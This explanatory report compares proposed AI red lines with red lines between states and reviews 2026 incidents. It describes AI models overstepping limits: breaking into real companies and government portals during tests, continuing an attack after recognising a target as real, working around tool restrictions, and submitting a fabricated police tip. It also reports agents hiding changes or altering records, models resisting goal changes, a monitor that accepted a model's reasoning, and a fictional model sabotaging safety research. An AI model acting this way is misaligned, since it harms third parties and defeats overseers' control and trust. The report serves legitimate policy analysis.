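# Red lines on AI system behavior and red lines on state conduct

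## What do AI red lines forbid, and how do they differ from red lines between states?

A red line is a limit that someone declares in advance, promising to respond if another party crosses it. Governments use the phrase to warn other governments. In recent years, scientists, campaigners and UN officials have also used it for limits on artificial intelligence. Some of these are use red lines, which prohibit people or governments from doing certain things with AI, such as a government giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others are behavioral red lines, which prohibit an AI system from doing certain things, such as copying itself without permission. A government breaks the nuclear rule by choice, but an AI system might copy itself without any government, or even its developer, having decided that it should. Such an unintended crossing fits poorly with the way states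 use red lines against each other.

### Red lines between states

On 20 August 2012, seventeen months into the Syrian conflict, US President Barack Obama warned that the use or movement of chemical or biological weapons by Bashar al-Assad's forces would be a "red line" for American military intervention, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012). Obama spoke of "enormous consequences" and said that Washington had told every player in the region, according to Democracy Now!'s *Obama Threatens Military Action if Syria Uses Chemical Weapons* (2012). In April 2013, the White House wrote to two senators that it had also warned Assad's government, both publicly and privately. On 30 August 2013, Obama announced that US officials had concluded with high confidence that the Syrian regime had killed well over 1,000 people in a chemical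 attack, including hundreds of children, according to the Obama administration's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Toomas H. Ilves of Estonia* (2013). The United States did not strike that autumn and instead agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical arsenal.

A state that draws a red line for another government assumes that government can hear the warning, can choose whether to heed it, and expects a response if it does not. Assad's government met at least the first two conditions, but it is harder to say whether it expected a response. Altman and Powers (2022) point out in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore a red line, which leaves the government that drew it with an awkward choice.

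Obama was attempting deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening to penalize the actor afterwards. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, for example by handing out gas masks to potential victims. Both can work through law as well as weapons. Maass (2025) argues that legal responses to "gray zone" aggression, meaning hostile acts short of open war, work best when they aim at denial, because the aggressors are careful not to cross the clear lines on armed force. Obama's announcement in 2013 also depended on knowing who had committed the act. Lawyers distinguish that technical finding from attribution, the legal step of treating conduct as the act of a state.

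Dan Altman, a political scientist who co-wrote *When Redlines Fail*, has studied how governments draw red lines and how their opponents probe them. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger that wants to take something unilaterally and an adversary that sets red lines to stop it. The challenger uses a fait accompli, which *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) defines as imposing a limited gain without permission, in the hope that the other side will relent. Altman compares this to an armed criminal who, instead of shooting a man for his wallet or demanding it at gunpoint, grabs it and bets that the owner will not attack to get it back.

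Challengers make this bet where the line is vague. Two-thirds of the land grabs Altman counted since 1918 targeted gray areas, either islands lying awkwardly between two countries or ambiguous stretches of border. The bet often succeeds. Of the 36 island seizures in his count, one provoked a war, over the Falklands. He therefore expects only limited benefit from clear declarations, which he calls "no panacea", and thinks tripwires (troops stationed where an attacker cannot avoid them, as in West Berlin) are often better. Altman and Miller extend the argument to nuclear programs. A government that wants to stop one must decide which step to forbid (enriching uranium, building a weapon, or testing it), and whichever it chooses, the other side can still act just short of the line.

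Some analysts distrust the red line metaphor itself. Nigel Gould-Davies, writing about Russia's threats to the West, objects that it treats red lines as fixed, when what a state will really not accept can change radically and fast. But he and Altman both take for granted, as their field does, that the adversary understands the line and considers it before acting. A challenger that looks for gray areas, for example, has studied the wording and weighed the likely response.

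### The AI texts

The list that later campaigns cite came in March 2024 from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the Beijing statement, has five entries, each with "no AI system" or "no AI systems" as its grammatical subject. No system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", which also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability. None should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence. None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers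 or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

Three of the five entries forbid an ability rather than an act, so an idle system could still be over the line. The entry on copying applies only when a human decision is missing, so a copy that an engineer approves and helps to make does not violate it. Obama's warning, by contrast, was meant to prevent a human decision, one made by the government in Damascus.

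The signatories' enforcement proposals place duties on governments and developers. They want governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. They would make access to world markets depend on national rules that pass an international audit. Developers would have to show convincingly, by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the lines.

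A year later, in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and other members of a Forum council distinguished limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI systems behave. A behavioral limit binds the system whatever its user wants. For example, an AI agent must not spy through webcams, even if that would help with a legitimate request. The council members write that limits on use can work like other rules for people, with penalties after a violation. Limits on behavior are closer to the rules for other technologies, and may need design requirements, licensing and certification before anyone deploys the system.

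Their nine examples run from self-replication to defamation and discrimination, and they concede that several fail their own tests of clarity and universality. Permission matters here too, because the bans on entering computer systems, watching third parties, passing on private information and physically attacking people all allow at least some conduct that someone has authorized.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article that supporters of a later campaign published on the OECD's AI policy website, extends the engineering comparison by likening behavioral red lines to safeguards against reactor meltdowns and plane crashes from mechanical failure, which deterrence cannot prevent. The article says that fines, liability and criminal penalties "cannot deter" behavior that leads to irreversible loss of human control, meaning a situation in which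 AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is very costly or impossible. This claim confuses deterring such a loss with reversing it. A penalty cannot reverse the loss, but the prospect of one might still make a developer more careful beforehand. The article also acknowledges that the developers of many current language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within the lines, and says that in that case they must redesign them.

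The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) began on 22 September 2025, when the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at a high-level UN meeting, according to a press release by CeSIA (2025), the French Center for AI Safety. CeSIA manages the campaign with another nonprofit, The Future Society. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organizers don't endorse any particular line, but they give examples, grouped into uses and behaviors. They imagine enforcement through a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems and punish violations, and a technical body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

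In its Beijing statement, IDAIS wrote that no AI system should be able to copy itself without approval, while the campaign's example prohibits "the development and deployment" of systems that can. The campaign's version applies to companies, which can understand a rule and choose to follow it. This solves much of the problem with addressing the rule to a machine. It does not help when a developer is mistaken about what its system can do, which is the situation the Beijing entry on deception describes.

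### Where the campaign stands

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, no agreement of the kind the campaign asked for is in sight. Its organizers had hoped that by the end of the year either a resolution would start in the UN General Assembly or a group of willing states would launch treaty negotiations. The campaign has grown, however. By the end of July, the organizers counted more than 300 prominent signatories and over 90 organizations, and they had held six workshops in five countries. The same six worries came up at each workshop: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety.

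UN officials have taken up the phrase "red lines", though not always in the same sense. Secretary-General António Guterres made red lines the second of his four priorities when he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Under that heading he spoke about human rights, saying that AI must not entrench discrimination and that humans must make and answer for decisions in justice, healthcare and policing (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, 2026). Campaigners who went to Geneva with Global Partners' *Drawing the Line* (2026) wanted bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing. All of these limit what people do with AI. A government could accept them all without promising anything about systems that copy themselves, so some of the broad support for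 "AI red lines" is support for different limits.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has come closer to the behavioral kind. In early September 2026 he called at the Human Rights Council for agreed international red lines, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. A week later he sent an open letter to countries and AI developers, according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had by then announced that models of theirs had broken out of testing environments. Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and wrote that the handful of states hosting the leading companies have a particular obligation to make those companies act responsibly, as Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) recounts.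 His point resembles what international lawyers call due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory or from activities under its control. (The "human rights due diligence" that he wants governments to demand of companies is a separate matter with a similar name.)

Türk has also asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), according to AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). RSI is when AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, an organization that convenes meetings on the subject, issued the statement on 24 September, the same week that more than 27 heads of state and government called for AI to remain under human control. The statement calls on governments to limit RSI until it is safe. It objects that companies now set, measure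 and judge their own limits, and says governments should use those limits to establish one common threshold that independent experts verify. Little of the statement follows the Beijing wording, in which the AI system is the subject of the sentence. Most of its other requests concern institutions: clear liability, an authority with enforcement powers, auditors who choose their own tests, incident reports, and the means to shut systems down.

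US support is unlikely. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the close of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That schedule would produce a framework by late 2027, about eleven months after the campaign's target date, and the framework would not have to prohibit anything.

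### Whose decision a crossing needs

The proposals can be sorted by whether they forbid uses or behaviors. For deterrence, it is more useful to sort them by who would have to decide to cross the line, because a threat would have to influence that party.

| Proposed red line | Who proposes it | Whose decision a crossing needs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system has authority to launch nuclear weapons | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | A government's |
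| No social scoring or mass surveillance with AI | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Usually a government's |
| No deployment of systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | A developer's, if it knows what the system can do |
| No development of systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | A developer's, if it knows of the defect |
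| No system copies itself without human approval | IDAIS | Nobody's |
| No system misleads its designers about its abilities | IDAIS | Nobody's |
| No recursive self-improvement until it is safe | AI Safety Connect | A developer's at the start, perhaps nobody's later |

When an AI system crosses a red line on its own, nobody has chosen the crossing. People did build the system, choose how thoroughly to test it and decide which computers it could reach, and any of those choices can be careless. If someone released a system on purpose to cross the line, there would be a person or a government to threaten.

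The United States and China have already agreed on one of these red lines, that humans and not AI should control nuclear weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites this as a sign that agreement is possible. It is a good sign for red lines on governments' own conduct, because each government can keep the nuclear promise by deciding to. Neither could promise as confidently that no AI system in its territory will ever copy itself.

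Recursive self-improvement is the mixed case because a company chooses to start it but may have less choice about what follows. The company starts it by assigning AI systems to research work, giving them computing power and letting them act on the results. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a process in which each AI develops a more advanced one, faster than the last time, until past a certain point the process sustains itself without human intervention. One professor interviewed for the paper expected that once AI systems can run whole research cycles, humans will become the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Companies would choose each removal, but they might lose control as a result without choosing to. Anthropic, one of the companies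 working at this frontier, warned in 2026 that humans could lose control of AI, in a post on self-improvement covered by Daily Sabah's *Anthropic warns humans could lose control of AI, urges industry pause* (2026).

The effect of a red line therefore depends heavily on where in this process it is drawn. The Beijing wording forbids self-improvement "without explicit human approval and assistance", so a company that approves the whole loop would cross the line only when people stop assisting. The AI Safety Connect statement would apply earlier, because it asks for limits on RSI whether or not anyone has approved it. Altman and Miller describe the same choice between early and late lines for nuclear programs. An early line applies while a company or government can still be persuaded to change its decision, but it also forbids much that is harmless. A line closer to the danger may come after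 the last decision has been made.

### What AI researchers say for and against

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere about red lines in August and September 2025. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about red lines, and even the supporters saw difficulties. The sample was not random (182 people were invited), so the split is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks, and the researchers' reasons are more informative than the number on each side.

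The best case for a fixed line came from a former researcher at a leading company, who called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even if a rule is crude, everybody can see what it requires. A forecaster made the main objection, which is that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the risk that prompted it. People fear "autonomous self-improvement", for example, but it is hard to measure, and a test score that is easy to check may mean little. The campaigners on the OECD's site would define what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrow the gray area case by case until what is left is negligible. They consider self-replication a good candidate for this approach and power-seeking a hard one. The land grabs Altman describes suggest why the remaining ambiguity matters when a line restrains companies or governments, since they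 can read the definition and go as far as it allows.

Other objections concerned enforcement and timing. One company researcher thought getting people to verify their compliance would be "a nightmare". Some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Another interviewee said that a line drawn too early could block useful work, while one drawn too late would be no use when it was needed. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, where outsiders would have trouble seeing that a line had been crossed.

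Several of the skeptics wanted transparency instead, and five stated a clear preference for it. This would mean mandatory reports on how far AI research has become automated and more outside visibility into the models that companies use internally. A reporting duty does not prevent anything by itself, but it has the advantage of applying to a company, which can understand the duty, comply with it and expect a penalty for failing to report.

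## Have AI systems crossed such lines without anyone deciding that they should?

AI systems have crossed at least one such line. One of the nine examples given by the World Economic Forum's council members was a ban on AI systems entering other people's computer systems without authorization. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did this during tests, and nobody had told them to enter those particular systems. There is less evidence that AI systems have crossed the lines that worry campaigners most. The published accounts describe break-ins, misuse of websites and a false statement to the police, but no system copying itself onto outside computers.

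Most of this evidence comes from the companies, and they found much of it late. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed an escape in July, and OpenAI discovered a break-in at an Australian government website while checking its older records for the same reason. The number of known cases therefore depends on how hard companies look and whether they report embarrassing findings.

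### Break-ins during hacking tests

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests how well it can hack. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers often switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for hacking, to measure everything it can do. Safety then depends on keeping the model inside the simulated network.

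On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations. These models did not have to escape, because the test machines had a live internet connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, knew about the connection, which resulted from a misunderstanding between them. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access.

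The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

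In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the model not behaving as its developers intend). Six weeks later it had changed its mind. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, and had searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. It had also rerun the models from points partway through the incidents, changing the evidence they were given. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint, which had looked encouraging in July, may have been luck.

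Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to "recklessness". It also regrets drawing strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. The new diagnosis matters because a faulty connection is easy to repair, but the connection explains only how the models reached real companies, not why one of them kept attacking a company it had identified as real.

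The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience after deliberately connecting Mythos 5 to the internet. In nine of AISI's 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, compared with six in 141,006 in Anthropic's review. The two figures are hard to compare because Anthropic's covers many models and tests, and most tests of this kind have no internet connection. Still, AISI's result suggests that Anthropic's number was low more because the models' access was restricted than because of how the models behave. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

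In a similar case during a security test in May, Google's Gemini model guessed the credentials for websites belonging to three real companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Google says the model stopped each time. The company did not disclose the episode until the Wall Street Journal approached it.

### Ordinary tasks

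The Australian case is harder to explain as a model that was told to hack something and hacked the wrong thing, because the OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). On 18 June, during an internal test, it entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It reached four government systems in all. Hall, in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, describes the case as apparently a first and refers to "health care records", but Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, say that the agent did not access any individual's medical records.

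OpenAI discovered the break-in in mid-August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by emailing a public inbox. Staff read the email the next day and informed the country's signals intelligence agency four days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI apologized, saying it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, and later faced questions from an Australian inquiry, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

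On 9 October, Anthropic reported its own cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in their own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

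Several of these episodes began with legitimate work. Bot Mutiny describes a model that needed a scientific tool on a university's server, could not reach it, and ended up running commands on the server. Mythos 5, helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic calls most of the behavior "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a bad sign for behavioral red lines, which rely on a system stopping at a restriction.

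Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. That seems fair for the examples it describes, but the company was assessing itself. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a group that works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure and said it underlined the need for credible outside verification.

The false statement to the police came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. Late on 18 July, it landed on a page of PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, that described an unsolved killing and invited tips. The model filled in the form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It submitted the tip with the name and contact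 fields blank.

Anthropic's instructions had forbidden Haiku to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but not to submit forms. Governments look for gaps like this when they probe each other's red lines, but Haiku seems to have come upon this one without looking for it. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though an investigator reading the tip could not have known that.

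No investigator read the submission, because the website's records had it marked as spam. Anthropic noticed it on 28 September, ten weeks after the event, and informed the police on 7 October (8 October according to Anthropic's own report). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They found no sign of a breach, but said that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present fabricated information as if it came from a witness. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police also said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

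Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It moved some public tests offline, stopped others, and began transferring its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also changing how it trains its models, though it acknowledges that training alone is not yet enough. Some protection was already in place by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that checks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, blocks the action before it runs, and alerts a person. The Philadelphia tip came six weeks before that announcement. Anthropic says its newer tools blocked every case in the October report in testing.

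### Tests of copying and of staying within limits

The Beijing statement's first red line concerns systems that copy or improve themselves. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, 20 families of tasks that test the steps of self-replication. To replicate, a model would have to obtain money and computing power, copy out its own weights (the files of numbers that make up the model), install them on a new machine, and keep running there. The institute tested five leading models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they did not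 yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving quickly.

Those models are now several generations old. One of the 2026 incidents informally suggests what has changed. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package. The account required an email address, and getting one seemed at first to require a phone number. The model tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, failed, and found another way to register. A single run cannot replace a benchmark, but in this one the model looked for money and got past a registration barrier, which RepliBench measured as separate tasks. This was still far from replication, because the 15 outside systems ran a program that Mythos 5 had written, not the model itself. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of the three incidents it disclosed in July.

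Anthropic has better numbers on whether models stay within limits, from simulated versions of its own incidents and those at other companies. One simulation is a capture-the-flag task with a fault that leaves the only solution outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action there about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so 30% may overestimate how often they would do so on the real internet.

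It may also be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Its concern is that a model will recognize a test and behave differently because of it. Mythos 5, at least in its written reasoning, did the reverse and treated the real internet as a test. In both cases, a result from a simulation is an unreliable guide to what the same model will do outside one.

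Monitoring has a related weakness. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor, too, accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. But the company's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior.

In other experiments, models have done things that look more like disobedience. Anthropic's case studies from July 2026 describe agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. Some acted against the user's instructions for motives of their own, such as protecting another model. The scenarios were artificial, so they show that such behavior is possible but not how common it is. Anthropic found no such behavior in its four real break-ins. In each, one copy of the model was working on its assigned task and did not try to evade oversight.

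### How far this is from losing control

None of the known incidents amounted to the loss of control that campaigners fear. Anthropic's four break-ins took place in runs that ended after roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The company could stop all its hacking tests on the day it suspected a problem.

Smaller losses of control did occur. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view control comes in degrees, and one group can lose it while another keeps it. Anthropic wanted its tests to stay inside a simulation, and for months some of them did not. The paper also cites a proposal to rank losses of control by severity and persistence. The 2026 incidents would rank low on persistence, but people remained unaware of them for about two months in Australia and ten weeks in Philadelphia,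 and a more capable system might do a good deal in that time.

There has been no known incident between states either. The closest case is the one in Australia, where an American company's agent entered the government's systems. But Albanese raised it with OpenAI, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the US government ordered the test or knew about it. Whether international law could attribute such an act to the United States is a separate question. A government on worse terms with Washington might have been slower to believe that the break-in was an accident.

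### What people chose

A person who does something, or instructs a system to do it, has chosen the act. Someone who knowingly creates conditions in which it might happen has chosen only the risk, as a driver does by speeding. Sorting the incidents this way shows how much human choice was behind them.

| Incident | What people decided to do | What they chose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models reach Hugging Face | Run a hacking test in an isolated environment that had an unknown flaw | Neither the act nor this risk |
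| Claude models break into outside organizations (four incidents) | Run hacking tests without the usual safeguards, believing there was no internet connection | Neither the act nor this risk |
| Mythos 5 affects real people in British tests | Run a hacking test without the usual safeguards, with the internet switched on | The risk |
| OpenAI agent enters Australian government systems | Have an agent research medicine spending | Probably the risk, if they gave it internet access |
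| Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to police | Have a model perform tasks on random live web pages | The risk |
| Other cases in Anthropic's October report | Let models use live websites in tests and internal work | The risk |
| Gemini enters three companies' websites | Run a security test | Unclear |

In every case where the facts are reasonably clear, nobody chose the act itself. But in about half the cases in the table, somebody chose to let a model act on the real internet, and that decision led to the harm. These people may have badly underestimated the risk. Anthropic evidently considered what Haiku might do on a stranger's website, since it wrote a list of prohibitions, but the list was too short.

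The people who chose neither may still be partly to blame. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests in real time could have prevented its models' break-ins or made them less likely. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw, which is harder to guard against. Since July 2026, every major developer has had reason to know that a model in a hacking test may attack real companies if it finds a way out, so a developer that now runs such a test without checking for routes to the internet is choosing the risk.

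However accidental the crossings were, the developers chose when to report them. OpenAI knew about the Australian break-in for almost four weeks before it sent its email, and Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police.

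## Can an AI system itself be deterred?

Threats are unlikely to stop today's AI systems from crossing a red line. A developer that controls a system can block its actions or retrain it, and both are more reliable than a threat. If the system escapes, people lose those tools and most of what they could threaten it with. But some researchers think future systems would respond to threats if they had money or legal rights to lose.

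Deterrence by punishment works only if the target perceives the threat, connects the punishment to its own act, values something the other side can take away, and expects to keep that thing if it complies. A government that believes its enemies will overthrow it whatever it does, for example, has no reason to give up its weapons.

### While the developer is in control

Making an AI system aware of a threat is the easy part of deterring it. Current models can read a warning and reason about it. A developer can include the warning in the instructions for every task, which is necessary because by default a model does not remember earlier conversations.

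It is harder for an AI system to connect the punishment to its own act. The system has to recognize that it is doing what the rule forbids. In the 2026 break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was simulated, so a penalty for attacking real companies would have seemed irrelevant. The punishment also has to matter to whatever committed the act. The copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police had presumably stopped running long before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic could still withdraw or retrain the model, but that threat would influence a copy only if it cared about the others. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research group Forethought, allows for both extremes: copies that value each other's gains as their own and copies that are indifferent to them.

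There is some evidence that models have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite experiments in which existing systems resisted attempts to change their goals, which suggests that retraining might work as a threat. But a model's goals may change from one task to the next, so a threat might work in one setting and do nothing in another. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* calls this inconsistency in goals "value incoherence".

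Today's AI systems have the least reason to expect that obedience will prevent their shutdown. Companies routinely replace old models with better ones, however well they behaved. A model that understood this would see little difference between being shut down for crossing a red line and being shut down on schedule.

A developer can cut off a system's internet connection without meeting any of the four conditions, and this works even if the system has never heard of the rule. If the system also holds back because it expects to fail, that is deterrence by denial. *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, imagines such a case. A fictional model called CoCo-Q wants power and finds security holes in its data center, but decides that exploiting them isn't worth the risk of getting caught. It still secretly sabotages safety research, where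 its work is hard to check. A system that responds to the risk of detection is therefore deterred only where it thinks people can detect what it does.

### After it has escaped

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that deterrence might not make sense against a powerful AI system that got out of human control. Deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behavior to avoid punishment, and they doubt that such a system would have those incentives or make decisions that way. Economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect once the system could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

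The part of this argument about how the system would think is weak. Generous and colleagues describe the AI as highly capable and "self-preserving". Such a system would probably notice a threat to destroy it, and it would have something to lose.

A much stronger argument against deterrence is that people would have little left to threaten an AI system with. Sanctions and bombs work against a state because it has territory, trade and a capital city. A system running on computers in dozens of countries would have none of these, and destroying some copies would leave the others. It would also have little reason to believe that good behavior would save it. A government that could find and delete every copy would probably do so at once instead of issuing a warning, and without that ability its threat would be much weaker.

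Their recommendations involve no threats against the AI. They want disciplined monitoring, including an isolated computer for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions. They want more secrecy, because developers now train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behavior. They also want teams and resources ready in case a malicious system escapes.

### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, agree that threats would fail at present, but they attribute this to the law. AI systems are property, so a company can delete or reprogram one whenever its goals differ from the company's, and the state will support the company. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a game, with illustrative payoffs, between humans and an AI with somewhat different goals. Humans can "attack" by shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI, and the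 AI can attack by permanently disempowering humans.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this standard prisoner's dilemma, the AI and the humans each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and receive a payoff of 1,000 each, although they would have received 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening to shut the AI down for misbehaving doesn't deter it, because it already expects its owner to shut it down for having the wrong goals.

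A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only if the payoffs are favorable. In one version, a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, and humans exploit the AI but leave it 1,500, enough to make obeying better for it than revolting. They keep the other 3,500. If the attack is worth only 3,999, no such bargain exists, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone.

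Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking. The AI would also have property to lose, so courts could fine it or bar it from certain business, with larger penalties for worse violations. One duty they suggest would forbid AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. This is close to the Beijing statement's rule on self-improvement, except that the penalty would fall on the AI itself.

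The argument usefully identifies what is missing from a threat against today's systems, but as a plan it depends heavily on trust. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even with contracts, each side still does best by attacking if it expects the other to attack. They also leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. This is too optimistic, because if each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. On these numbers, an AI that saw a 0.1% chance before each new trade that humans would end the arrangement would do better to attack.

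The plan also applies only to systems of moderate power. The article counts today's systems among the weaker ones, which people can control without the plan. An extremely powerful AI could win a conflict with almost no losses and might need nothing from humans. Property could help a moderately powerful system become an extremely powerful one, so the article proposes harsh penalties for violations that would make an AI harder to govern.

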